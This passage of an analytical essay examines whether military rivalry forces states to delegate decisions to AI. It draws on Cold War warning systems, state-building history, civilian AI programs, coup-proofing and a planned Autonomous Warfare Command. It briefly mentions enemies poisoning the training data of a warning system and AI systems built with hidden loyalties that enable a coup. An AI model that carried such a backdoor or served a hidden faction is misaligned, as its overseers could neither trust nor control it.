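In 1979 and 1980, officers discovered that attack warnings were false by checking the individual sensors, which had detected nothing. Software that merged all the evidence into one figure, such as a 94 percent chance of attack, could hide this kind of disagreement between a warning and the sensors. The figure would also be hard to test without real attacks to compare it with. RSIS adds that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that the system ignored certain threats, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis.

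Agahi makes the related point that a program may be good at detecting a launch but poor at judging whether it is an attack, a test or a mistake. Petrov relied on an idea about how Americans would fight a war, which did not come from any sensor. A language model could be told to consider such things, but its judgment would seem more objective to the president than a nervous lieutenant colonel's. Automation bias would be a particular problem because the president would have only minutes to question that judgment and has probably never practiced doing so.

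If planning software ranks the possible responses, a president with six minutes will probably choose from the top of the list, and whoever set the ranking criteria months earlier will have made part of the decision. Officers had similar influence during the Cold War, when they wrote the war plans that gave presidents a short list of options. But those officers could explain why an option was on the list, and a president who asked early enough could have it changed. With AI, a president could keep some of that influence by reviewing the criteria in peacetime and insisting that the list always include waiting for more evidence.

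## Whether rivalry reaches civilian administration

According to the compulsion argument, the pressure to delegate spreads from armed forces to tax offices, ministries and welfare agencies. Military rivalry has changed civilian administration before. Many scholars think European states acquired most of their officials, tax rolls and account books because they had wars to pay for.

### Tilly on war and the tax office

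The best-known version of this view comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares early European rulers to racketeers who sell protection whether or not people want it. A king who hoped to defeat his neighbors needed soldiers, taxes to pay them, and assessors, accounts and police to collect the taxes. This administration outlasted the war, and more expensive activities generally left more of it behind.

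Taxes rarely fell back to their old level when peace came. Britain's wars against Napoleon raised its taxes from 15 to 24 percent of national income. In France, war borrowing had raised the crown's debt to about 3 billion francs by 1715, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Rulers only wanted money for the next campaign, but raising it led to modern bureaucracies that nobody had to plan.

The same pressure produced very different administrations, however. Prussia was fairly poor and needed an immense bureaucracy to support an army as large as its neighbors'. England had a richer commercial economy and drew much of its revenue from customs and excise, which are cheap to collect, so it needed only a relatively small bureaucracy. Rivalry forced both countries to raise money, but their economies determined how many officials they needed to do it. A government today could likewise need more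 revenue to keep up with a rival and still raise it without letting software decide how much tax people owe.

### Prussia after 1806

The Prussian statesman Karl August von Hardenberg applied the compulsion argument to civil government in 1807. Napoleon had routed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace of 1807, and it had to pay France 120 million francs. That September Hardenberg sent the king a plan for reform, *On the Reorganization of the Prussian State*, which warned that a state that rejected the principles of the French Revolution "must either look to its downfall or to their forced adoption".

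Over the next few years, Prussia ended hereditary serfdom, let people enter most trades if they paid a tax, and gave its towns self-government. It also reorganized its central government. In *Nassau Memorandum on Administrative Reform in Prussia*, Stein had urged the king to abolish his cabinet of personal advisers and form a council of state. The king replaced the cabinet with five ministries, each responsible for one field across the whole kingdom. In *The Prussian Reformers and their Impact on German History*, Schulze (1999) thinks these measures shared the goal of making the state efficient enough to survive the emergency. Even self-government for the towns was urgent partly because the state could no longer meet its financial obligations to them.

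Defeat clearly hurried these reforms, but Prussia had already begun to change. It had issued a new legal code in 1794 and started to reform its taxes and tariffs in 1804. It also had people who could carry out reforms, because it had required lawyers to pass a state examination since 1755 and all high officials since 1770. Several German states allied with Napoleon made similar changes, in some respects sooner and more thoroughly. They were following his model under his protection, so fear of conquest can't have been their main reason.

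Prussia also chose which French principles to adopt. Hardenberg wanted "democratic principles" under a king, and thought pure democracy could wait until the year 2440. The government promised a national assembly in 1810, but Prussia regained its rank as a great power by 1815 without a parliament and did not have one until 1848. Schulze explains that the reforming officials saw themselves as the true representatives of the nation and considered a parliament rather a nuisance. Few states have been in greater danger than Prussia was in 1807. Rivalry forced it to change its administration, but even then officials decided much of what the changes would be.

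### Money and victory in 374 battles

In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue that war leads rulers to build up their administrations only when money largely determines who wins. In their model, a ruler can centralize his tax system only by fighting or buying off the local nobles who control it. As a made-up example, suppose two rulers fight over revenue worth 100, and centralizing would cost one of them 10. If the extra money raises his chance of winning by 2 percentage points, his expected gain is only 2, so he should leave the nobles alone. If it raises his chance by 15 points, he should centralize. But the ruler of a divided kingdom, who would have to spend 20 on his nobles, would still lose by centralizing, so he drops out of the competition.

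To test this, the two economists collected data on 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. The side with more tax revenue won less than half the time before 1650, but after that it won more often than its opponents, and a bigger revenue advantage brought a better chance of victory. The economists attribute the change to the rising cost of fortresses, standing armies and navies. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from about 55 to 63 percent.

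The evidence that money mattered more after 1650 is weak. Only 38 battles from before 1650 have enough data for the comparison, along with 215 from after. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the earlier period and 0.62 in the later one, but the difference is only about a third of its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory and do not claim to have identified causes.

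Their findings on divided states bear more directly on the compulsion argument. They measure taxation as the number of days of an urban worker's wages the state collected per person. In England the figure rose from 1.5 in 1500 to 15.5 by the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650, taxation declined in a third of the half-century periods for divided states, but in only an eighth of those for more cohesive ones. Intense rivalry therefore accompanied better administration in some states and worse in others. Poland ceased to exist as a state because it fell behind, but the Ottoman Empire lasted into the twentieth century.

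### Latin America's wars

Latin America is the standard counterexample to Tilly's argument. *Blood and Debt* (Centeno 1997) examines eleven countries that spent much of the nineteenth century fighting wars with one another or civil wars. Their budgets went mostly to soldiers and debt, as in Europe, but their tax offices hardly grew. Brazil and Chile never raised even half as much revenue per person as Britain, and at least two-thirds of their revenue came from customs duties, which a few soldiers in the main ports could collect.

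These governments had easier ways to pay for war than taxing people at home. Brazil increased its paper money from 29 million to 151 million milreis during its war with Paraguay, and also borrowed in London. Peru sold guano, a fertilizer made of bird droppings, and abolished other taxes. Many governments also lacked the staff to collect domestic taxes. Ecuador's officials had still not mastered double-entry bookkeeping after the 1860s. Centeno concludes that war strengthens an administration only if the government has to raise the money at home, already has a working bureaucracy, and has the support of enough powerful people to make domestic taxes worth collecting.

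In a later book, Centeno called Latin America's international wars few and limited, and many scholars think this is why the region's states are weak. Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back in*, shows that the description fits the twentieth century much better than the nineteenth. Between 1820 and 1914, Latin American states fought eight international wars and European states fought eleven. The Latin American wars lasted an average of 25 months and killed 1.23 percent of the population, compared with six months and 0.29 percent in Europe.

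Schenoni argues that war's effect on the state depended on who won. He compares winners and losers from 1865 to 1913, controlling for exports, army size, schooling and other factors. Defeat left a country with 391 fewer miles of railway on average and less government revenue per person. He puts the drop in revenue at 20 percent, although his coefficient implies about 17 percent. In his account, victory strengthened the politicians who wanted a strong central government, while defeat discredited them. After Paraguay lost its war in 1870, leading families divided up the public land and kept the state small.

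The result is based on only six defeated countries, one of which, Paraguay, suffered about as badly as any country in modern history. Prussia is a counterexample, since its defeat brought reformers to power. The most likely reason is that Prussia had many trained officials ready to take over, which fits Centeno's second condition.

Borrowing may also have mattered less than Centeno thought. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, which covers the region up to 1913, reports that conflict between states either had no effect on tariff revenue and loans or reduced them. Currencies also fell during these conflicts, which suggests that governments mostly printed money to pay for them. Coups and civil wars were about twice as likely during international wars, so rivalry could damage an administration as well as build one.

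These studies suggest that war has strengthened civil administration when money decided the outcome, the government had to raise that money from its own people, and it had officials who could do so. Today, the condition most often missing may be the need to raise money at home. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* describes a common view that states since 1945 have paid for their wars largely with foreign resources, so war no longer builds states as it once did. Ukraine fits this view only in part. Foreign governments have covered much of its civilian budget since 2022, but its own taxpayers pay most of the army's wages.

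### From a rival's threat to a civil office

There are several ways rivalry could push a civil office to automate, and some connect the office to a war much more directly than others.

Cyber defense is the most direct route by which rivalry reaches civilian administration, because a rival's hackers can attack civilian agencies remotely. In December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia shut down many of its state registers, some for weeks. Attackers can spread through a network within minutes, so an agency has good reason to let software cut off an infected computer without human approval. But this delegates a decision that technicians used to make. A pension office could automate all of its network defenses and still have people decide every disputed pension.

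Once a war has begun, mobilization links rivalry to civilian administration almost as directly, because an army needs to know who is fit to serve and who is exempt. Ukraine's Defense Ministry launched an app called Reserve+ in 2024, which can grant some deferrals by checking state registers. Under a 2023 Russian law, a call-up notice counts as served seven days after it appears in an electronic register, whether or not the man has read it. Both systems replace decisions or actions by local officials, but they apply fixed rules and don't need advanced AI.

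Industrial output matters in a long war, and a ministry that takes a year to license an explosives factory delays the supply of shells. AI could read the application faster, but the government could also drop some of the requirements, as many have done in wartime.

Revenue was Tilly's main channel, but it is less direct now that rich states can borrow for years before they have to raise taxes. Better collection could still pay for a lot of weapons. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, estimated that taxpayers failed to pay about $696 billion on time for 2022, not far below what the country spends on defense. Yet the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025, which suggests that Washington does not see tax collection as part of its rivalry with China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said AI would help to keep up collections, but the cuts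 came from a campaign to shrink the government.

Economic competition is the least direct channel. Faster permits and courts may attract investment, which may raise growth, which may pay for a stronger army. Each step takes years, and many other things affect the result.

### What six governments have delegated

Governments announced many civilian AI programs in 2025 and 2026. Most delegate preparatory work, such as drafting and sorting, to AI and leave the formal decision to an official.

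| Country | Program | What AI does | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medicare pilot in six states, from January 2026 | Screens requests for certain treatments; a clinician must make any refusal | Waste and fraud |
| China | 70 "AI employees" in Shenzhen's Futian district, from February 2025 | Drafts and checks documents, sorts residents' requests | Efficiency |
| Britain | Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants, from January 2025 | Summarizes documents, sorts replies to public consultations | Cost |
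| United Arab Emirates | Office for AI-assisted lawmaking, announced in April 2025 | Drafts laws and suggests amendments | Speed, world leadership |
| Estonia | Bürokratt, a network of public-service chatbots; AI tools in schools from September 2025 | Answers questions, helps pupils study | Service, skills |
| Ukraine | Diia.AI, an assistant on the government's services portal, from September 2025 | Answers questions, issues income certificates | Convenience |

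The United States comes closest to giving rivalry as its reason for using AI in civilian administration. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that April the White House told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster. The same guidance required human oversight where AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The reasons given for particular programs are more ordinary. Officials defended the pilot in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, as a way to stop paying for useless treatments. Suppliers also encouraged adoption. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies its chatbot for $1 each for a year, so an agency could adopt it for its low price, regardless of any rivalry with China.

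China's national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers government as well as science, industry and consumption, and presents AI mainly as a source of growth. Under national guidelines issued that October, government offices should use large models in a supporting role and guard against invented answers. These documents do not suggest that the government feels forced to replace its officials with AI, but they may omit a good deal, particularly about police work.

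The British government justified its plans with an estimate that full use of digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. The Emirates promised more from AI than the others did, predicting that it would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster and announcing that an AI system would join the cabinet as an adviser from January 2026. Prestige is a likely motive, since the Emirati government stressed that it would be among the first in the world. If ministers approve AI-drafted laws without reading them closely, the software can determine much of their content, but people outside the cabinet cannot easily tell whether this is happening.

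Estonia and Ukraine both face a threat from Russia, but their digital governments have mixed origins. Estonia moved its services online from around 2000, largely because a country of 1.3 million has few people to staff government offices. Some of its older, rule-based systems already decide routine benefit claims by themselves, which is more delegation than most of the new chatbots involve. Ukraine launched the Diia app in 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion, to make services convenient and reduce opportunities for bribery.

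The Russian threat has more clearly affected where Estonia and Ukraine keep their data. Estonia stores copies of its most important registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep working if a foreign power occupied its territory. Ukraine's parliament changed the law a week before the 2022 invasion to let the government move its data to servers abroad. In both cases, fear of a rival led to better backups but did not much change how officials and software divide the work.

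### Threatened states and offices close to war

If rivalry drives civilian adoption, threatened states should delegate more than safe ones, and offices close to war should delegate more than the rest.

Comparing countries gives little support to the idea that rivalry drives the use of AI in civilian administration. Ukraine and Estonia are active adopters, but so are Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The most dramatic announcement came from Albania, a NATO member with no obvious enemy, which in September 2025 named an AI system called Diella its minister for public procurement in order to fight corruption. The United Nations' 2024 ranking of digital government, which measures online services and is weak evidence about AI, put Denmark first and Estonia second. Iceland, which has no army, came fifth, well ahead of the United States and China. Wealth and small size seem to predict digital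 government better than external threats do.

Comparing offices also weakens the argument that rivalry reaches civilian administration. Medicare, public consultations and income certificates have little to do with war, but all involve a large volume of similar cases, as one would expect if governments mainly wanted to save time and money. The best evidence for the argument is the mobilization registers in Russia and Ukraine, because two countries at war automated an office that directly supplies their armies with soldiers.

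This evidence is thin because no public data set records which decisions each government has delegated. Announcements have to serve as a substitute, and governments that seek prestige make more of them. The United States publishes lists of how its civilian agencies use AI, with more than 1,700 entries for 2024, and the health department reported the most. But the lists leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where at least one office already issues finished reports without an analyst. We therefore can't use them to tell whether agencies whose work is closer to war use AI more. China and the United Arab Emirates publish nothing comparable.

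A better test would follow countries where the perceived threat changed suddenly. It rose sharply in Finland and Sweden after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but hardly changed in Portugal. Researchers could count the decisions made by software in each country's tax, welfare and licensing offices before and after the invasion, and check whether the number grew more in Finland and Sweden than in Portugal. They would also have to account for the capable chatbots that arrived later that year, which affected all three countries.

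### Economic growth as a slower penalty

Defenders of the compulsion argument can reply that this is a test for the wrong kind of pressure. Power now depends on economic growth, they might say, so a state with an inefficient administration loses power relative to its rivals slowly and without a war. Their best example is the Soviet Union. Its planners ran a wasteful economy for decades while competing with a much richer rival, and the country broke up in 1991 without being invaded. But nationalism, low oil prices and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also contributed. North Korea has managed its economy even worse and still exists, although neighboring South Korea's economy is more than fifty times as large.

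How soon the penalty arrives depends on how much growth a better administration adds. If two economies start out equal and one grows faster by *g* a year, it will be one and a half times as large as the other after about

ln(1.5)/*g* = 0.405/*g* years.

A growth advantage of 0.2 percentage points would take about 200 years to open that gap, and an advantage of one point would take about 40. The British estimate of £45 billion is about 1.5 percent of national income. Even if the government achieved all of it, the gain would come once and would not permanently raise the country's growth rate. The money would still be useful, since it equals about three-quarters of the British defense budget.

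Such a slow penalty gives governments time to watch others and copy what works. Countries can also compete economically without fearing attack, as Denmark and Sweden do for investors. If economic competition forces ministries to automate, the pressure does not depend on anarchy or military danger, and a treaty that ended every arms race would not remove it.

The reply becomes much stronger if AI makes very fast growth possible. An economy growing ten percentage points a year faster than its rival would gain 50 percent on it in about four years. Automated companies and laboratories would presumably produce most of that growth, but they would need power lines, factories and building sites, which officials must approve. Taking three years to approve a power line would sacrifice far more output in an economy that could grow by 12 percent a year than in one growing by 2 percent. A government in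 that position would have to speed up its permits. It could let AI decide them, but it could also let AI prepare each file for an official to sign, hire more officials, or require fewer permits.

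## Service cultures, fear of coups and civilian control as brakes

The fourth premise of the compulsion argument is that no domestic brake withstands pressure from rivals. Three such brakes have often slowed military change: officers' attachment to their own way of fighting, rulers' fear that their armed forces will overthrow them, and civilian politicians' control of money and law. But each can also speed it up when the officers, rulers or politicians expect to gain.

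### The horse cavalry

Service culture is the set of beliefs an army, navy or air force shares about what its work is and who should do it. It slows change because officers in peacetime largely judge their own innovations. They write the requirements for new weapons, design the exercises that test them and sit on the boards that promote younger officers. An officer who has spent twenty years learning to ride or fly has good reason to doubt a machine that would make that skill worthless.

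The military historian Edward Katzenbach gave the best-known account of this in "The Horse Cavalry in the Twentieth Century" (1958). He asked why armies kept mounted troops for decades after machine guns and barbed wire had made a charge close to suicidal. Britain gave up the lance as a weapon in 1903 and brought it back in 1909. Its 1907 cavalry manual taught that the rifle could not replace "the magnetism of the charge, and the terror of cold steel". Katzenbach blamed both a romantic attachment to the horse and the lack of any test short of war that could settle the matter. Even war did not always settle it, because cavalrymen could dismiss the trenches of the Western Front as an exception and point to Palestine, where mounted troops helped rout the Ottoman army in 1918.

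American cavalrymen had a better case, since they usually rode to a fight and then dismounted. *From Horses to Tanks* (Hayes, 2025) traces their long dispute over the tank. In 1920 Congress made the cavalry a separate branch and gave the tanks to the infantry. Adna Chaffee, a cavalry officer, called for a fully mechanized regiment in 1928 and later got around the rules by ordering tanks as "combat cars". In 1939 the chief of cavalry, General John Herr, was still telling Congress that mounted troops had "stood the acid test of war". He would accept tanks only if they were put under the mounted cavalry.

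Germany's victories in Europe persuaded the army to create a separate armored force under Chaffee in 1940, before the United States entered the war. The last big test came in Louisiana in September 1941, with 470,000 troops and 32,000 horses. In the first exercise, tanks slid off muddy roads and ran out of fuel, while the horses did well. In the second, George Patton's tanks surrounded the opposing army and forced it to surrender three days early. One mounted regiment still fought in the Philippines that December. Geaux Guard Museums' *The Last Hoofbeats* describes how the regiment delayed the Japanese so that other units could withdraw to Bataan, where the hungry garrison later ate the horses.

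Service culture delayed the tank by up to twenty years, but part of that delay was sensible. Pulliam, writing for the Warfare History Network, lists the cavalry's practical objections. Early tanks had no radios, could refuel only where trucks could reach them, and gave their crews such a poor view that enemy gunners usually saw them first. An army that bought thousands of them in 1925 would have had thousands of obsolete tanks by 1940. *Scapegoat Arm* (2007) argues that the cavalry became a scapegoat for defeats and slow modernization, and that historians have since judged it more kindly.

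Not every officer who failed to support the tank was attached to horses. The historian Alexander Bielakowski, whom Hayes cites, identifies a group of cavalry officers who either had no opinion or kept it to themselves. Officers' caution about their careers can slow change, as conviction can. Nowowiejski (1994) argues in *Adaptation to Change* that the cavalry lost its say in how the army mechanized because it adapted slowly.

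### Pilots and their drones

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald study a more recent case, how the United States came to own its current uncrewed weapons. They argue that technology and foreign threats alone cannot explain these choices, because similar engineering could have produced a very different arsenal. They emphasize beliefs, especially that technology was revolutionizing war and that a country should keep its own soldiers out of danger. Advocates inside and outside the armed forces promoted these beliefs, and each service's identity affected which projects it took up. This helps explain why American forces entered the 2020s with many expensive, airplane-like drones and few cheap ones.

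Service identity has also affected how much the military services let drones do. The Air Force assigned its Predators to officers trained as pilots, who landed them by hand from a ground station. Many of the aircraft crashed on landing. The Army let enlisted soldiers operate the Gray Eagle, a closely related drone that takes off and lands by itself. Both services belonged to the same country and faced the same enemies, so rivalry can't explain why only the Army delegated landing.

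The US Navy landed an experimental uncrewed jet on an aircraft carrier in 2013. Three years later it dropped its plan for an uncrewed carrier aircraft that would scout and attack, and decided to buy one that would refuel piloted fighters. Cost and design disputes contributed to that decision, but the decision also left the most prestigious job to pilots.

Resistance can come from users as well as from those whose jobs are at stake. In "Battlefield Responses to New Technologies" (2019), Macdonald and Schneider surveyed Americans who call in air strikes from the ground. The respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when their own side's troops were close to the enemy. They were deciding whom to trust with their lives, not protecting careers as pilots, and that kind of distrust should fade if uncrewed weapons prove reliable.

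If service culture matters this much, armed forces should be less willing to delegate tasks that are central to a service's identity. The present pattern roughly fits. Navies let guns like Phalanx fire at incoming missiles automatically, a task that is not central to naval identity. AI has taken over work fastest from intelligence analysts and targeting staffs, who have prestige but no branch as powerful as the fighter pilots to defend it. However, these tasks also suit software unusually well, so the pattern does not prove that culture caused it.

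Service culture speeds up the delegation of decisions to AI once an organization defines itself by the new technology. In 2024, lawmakers proposed a drone branch for the US Army, and the Army's second-ranking civilian objected (Albon, 2024, *Drone corps proposal would disrupt US Army plans, says undersecretary*). Such a branch would have its own schools, promotions and generals, all depending on the continued growth of drones. Its officers might defend automation as stubbornly as Herr defended the horse, even against evidence that a person would do better.

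### Why rulers weaken their own armies

Coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make it harder for their own armed forces to overthrow them, slows delegation to AI because it often makes those forces worse at adopting new methods. In "Coup-Proofing" (1999), the defense analyst James Quinlivan describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq did it. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects. They built a second army alongside the regular one and several security agencies that watched the officers and one another. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular forces and spent heavily to keep everyone content.

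In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge explains how guarding against coups weakens armies in battle. Armies fight better when they promote able officers, train realistically, let commanders on the spot make decisions and share information between units. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to do the opposite in each case, because a talented general with well-trained troops, freedom to move them and good contacts in other units is well placed to overthrow him.

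One of her comparisons is between Iraq's army early and late in the war with Iran, so the country, ruler and enemy stay the same. To guard against a coup, Saddam Hussein had promoted officers for loyalty, limited their training and made them wait for permission from Baghdad. He invaded Iran with this army in 1980, but the invasion soon stalled, and by mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its lost land. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave part of the army, chiefly the Republican Guard, better officers, rehearsals for large attacks and more freedom to act. In April 1988 these units retook Faw in about a day and a half. Iran was exhausted by then, and Iraq had poison gas and American intelligence, so the reforms explain only part of the improvement.

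A rough calculation shows why a ruler might accept such losses. Suppose coup-proofing lowers the yearly risk of a coup by 3 percentage points but raises the chance of losing a war by 30 points, and either event would remove him. If *w* is the chance of war in a given year, coup-proofing keeps him safer as long as

0.03 > 0.30*w*, which means *w* < 10 percent.

In peacetime most rulers are well below that threshold. The threshold rises to 20 percent if only half of all defeats would remove the ruler. For a ruler already at war, *w* is near 100 percent, so he should loosen his control of the military. Saddam did so, but only after more than five years of war and a serious defeat.

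### Machines that do not mutiny

Rulers who distrust their officers have reasons both to refuse automation and to want it.

Leaders who fear a coup may refuse military AI because useful systems require much of what coup-proofing forbids. Software that matches targets to weapons works best when every unit shares its data, but a network that lets brigades find and strike targets together would also help them plot together. A commander with his own drones and planning software also needs fewer subordinates to agree before he acts.

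Rulers who fear coups may want military AI because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a machine does not refuse orders for reasons of conscience. Soldiers have ended many regimes by refusing to fire on a crowd. Software can also report everything an officer does, which lets a ruler give him better weapons without trusting him more.

But an army of machines would still leave a danger of a coup, from whoever controls its software. A general who wants power today has to win over or deceive many people, any of whom might inform on him. If one office could update every drone, he would need to control only that office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group seize power like this, especially if someone builds hidden loyalties into the systems. A careful ruler would presumably split control of the software among rival agencies that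 watch one another, as the rulers Quinlivan describes did with their armies. That would protect him but make the force slower and less able to work together.

China's army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Party committees make major decisions collectively. Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers since 2023, and in January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. A system built on joint decisions and close supervision is poorly suited to letting individual commanders authorize software to act within seconds.

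However, the Party also has an unusual reason to favor automated command, because it distrusts its officers and doubts their competence. Its publications have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and the purges have removed experienced people. Software that gave every commander the same recommended plan, and alerted Beijing when he departed from it, would address both problems. The most likely result is that officers in the field lose discretion to systems that headquarters controls. No public evidence shows how far this has gone, and the same distrust should make Xi reluctant to let any system act without Beijing's approval.

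Russia is an example of a coup-proofed state at war. Its security service, the FSB, watches the army from within, and since 2016 a National Guard under President Putin's former bodyguard has operated alongside the army. Another parallel force, the Wagner mercenary company, turned on the government in June 2023 and drove most of the way to Moscow, while regular troops did little to stop it. A ruler might conclude that he needs forces that would fight such a mutiny.

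Yet fear of coups does not seem to have kept autonomy out of Russian weapons. A drone like the V2U that searches for trucks near the front is no use for seizing a ministry, so Putin has little to fear from it. Coup-proofing should constrain much more strongly the use of automated headquarters, which direct whole armies, and most strongly the automation of nuclear launch, which leaders have kept for themselves or chosen subordinates. In both Russia and China, coup-proofing probably does more to limit who controls automated systems than to keep the armed forces from having them.

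### Civilians who push and civilians who restrain

Civilian control gives politicians final authority over armed forces through appointments, budgets and laws. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, the political scientist Barry Posen argues that civilians often use this power to make armed forces innovate. Left alone, armed forces prefer familiar methods, because change disrupts careers and makes planning harder. Politicians pay more attention to the balance of power and step in when a threat grows, often with the help of a dissenting officer who has the technical knowledge they lack.

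British air defense is his best case. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but from late 1937 the government insisted on fighters, which were cheaper and could protect the country. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding combined them with radar in the system that won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Rosen, who gives senior officers the main role in innovation, disagrees. The air force had worked on air defense since the First World War, so he thinks the politicians mainly sped up work officers had already begun.

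American experience with drones suggests that civilian leaders need a war to get the armed forces to adopt uncrewed systems quickly. In 2000, Congress passed a law setting the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces came nowhere near either target. In 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the front was "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force to bypass the usual process, and the number of drones over both countries rose fast.

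Legislatures can also restrain armed forces, because a program needs money and often legal authority. In practice, the same lawmakers also promote military AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes proposals in Congress to "both bound and bolster" the Pentagon's use of AI. The Senate committee's defense bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, but the committee also wants a new command to spread their use.

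Lawmakers usually move more slowly than the programs they regulate. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs an armed services subcommittee, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that its directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, contrasts the Pentagon's "wartime speed" with Congress's timetable. It calls for a law that guarantees a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, and argues that this would help keep forces effective.

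Civilians who lead a defense ministry can also remove brakes. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. That work would have produced much of the evidence a legislature needs to object.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The best current test of service culture and civilian control is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Hegseth argued that the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

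The command is meant to unite efforts that had multiplied during the year. In April, for instance, U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a separate organization with nearly the same name.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Hegseth | Plans a smaller command for autonomous warfare, under an existing one |
| April 2026 | Southern Command | Sets up its own autonomous warfare command |
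| June 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Backs a separate four-star command |
| July 2026 | Hegseth | Orders a single manager for uncrewed systems |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth | Announces the Autonomous Warfare Command |
| By 31 December 2026 | Project Agincourt | Is due to consult Congress on the command's powers |
| By 7 January 2027 | Pentagon | Is due to send the president its choice of commander |
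| 1 October 2027 | The command | Is due to begin operating |

Rivalry seems to have weakened some of these brakes. In two years the Pentagon went from resisting a drone branch in the Army to planning a four-star headquarters for all the services. Congress was ahead of the Pentagon. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) quotes committee staff who said Ukraine's drone service had partly inspired their proposal. Senator Tim Kaine voted against the defense bill but supported the amendment on the command. He called the amendment "permissive, not mandatory", though Liang describes the committee as wanting to mandate the command. Few legislators seem to object to faster drone adoption in itself.

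The services have kept a good deal of control, however. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. If those components control their own people and budgets, the new commander may be left to coordinate separate efforts he was supposed to unite. The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986 over the objections of senior officers, after the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. It has its own budget and buys its own equipment, but the services still supply its people.

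Money is a greater obstacle. The Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before. Defense One reports that more than $53 billion of this depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority outside the usual appropriations process. House appropriators backed the $1 billion in the regular budget. Novelly (2026), in *'A terrible risk'*, reports that leading Senate appropriators opposed another reconciliation bill for defense. In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to increase the number of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, notes that it is unclear how much this overlaps with the earlier request. Later that month, Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure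 issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported that the command's start-up money also depended on a reconciliation bill, whose passage was in doubt.

Congress's control over spending acts as a brake, but the senators applying it do not want less military technology. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats and faults the armed forces for learning too slowly from modern battlefields. It recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's regular request, for drones among many other things. It also moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money into the regular budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The senators are defending their power over spending, and they argue that steady money works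 better than a single large sum. If they win, the drones may arrive later but with steadier funding.

Some critics object to the command itself. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities expects it to duplicate work done elsewhere. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general whose institute receives money from weapons contractors, thinks it could put control too far from the commanders who need the drones. Deptula could be expected to defend the Air Force, but he may be right, since Ukraine's crews improved their drones by dealing directly with manufacturers. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that the command would act as a "sales team" for robotics. Service culture would then speed the adoption of autonomous systems instead of slowing it, because the command's officers would have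 careers in autonomy. Hegseth has already ordered new career paths for them.

Congress could still refuse the legislation, since a new combatant command needs legal authority. Vincent reports that under the Project Agincourt memorandum of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass a law. The Pentagon could probably build much of the organization this way, but a later secretary could revoke the delegation. The U.S. House of Representatives' defense bill text of 8 December also combines old and new systems. It would set autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels while extending a ban on retiring F-22 fighters and limiting cuts to the Reaper drone fleet.

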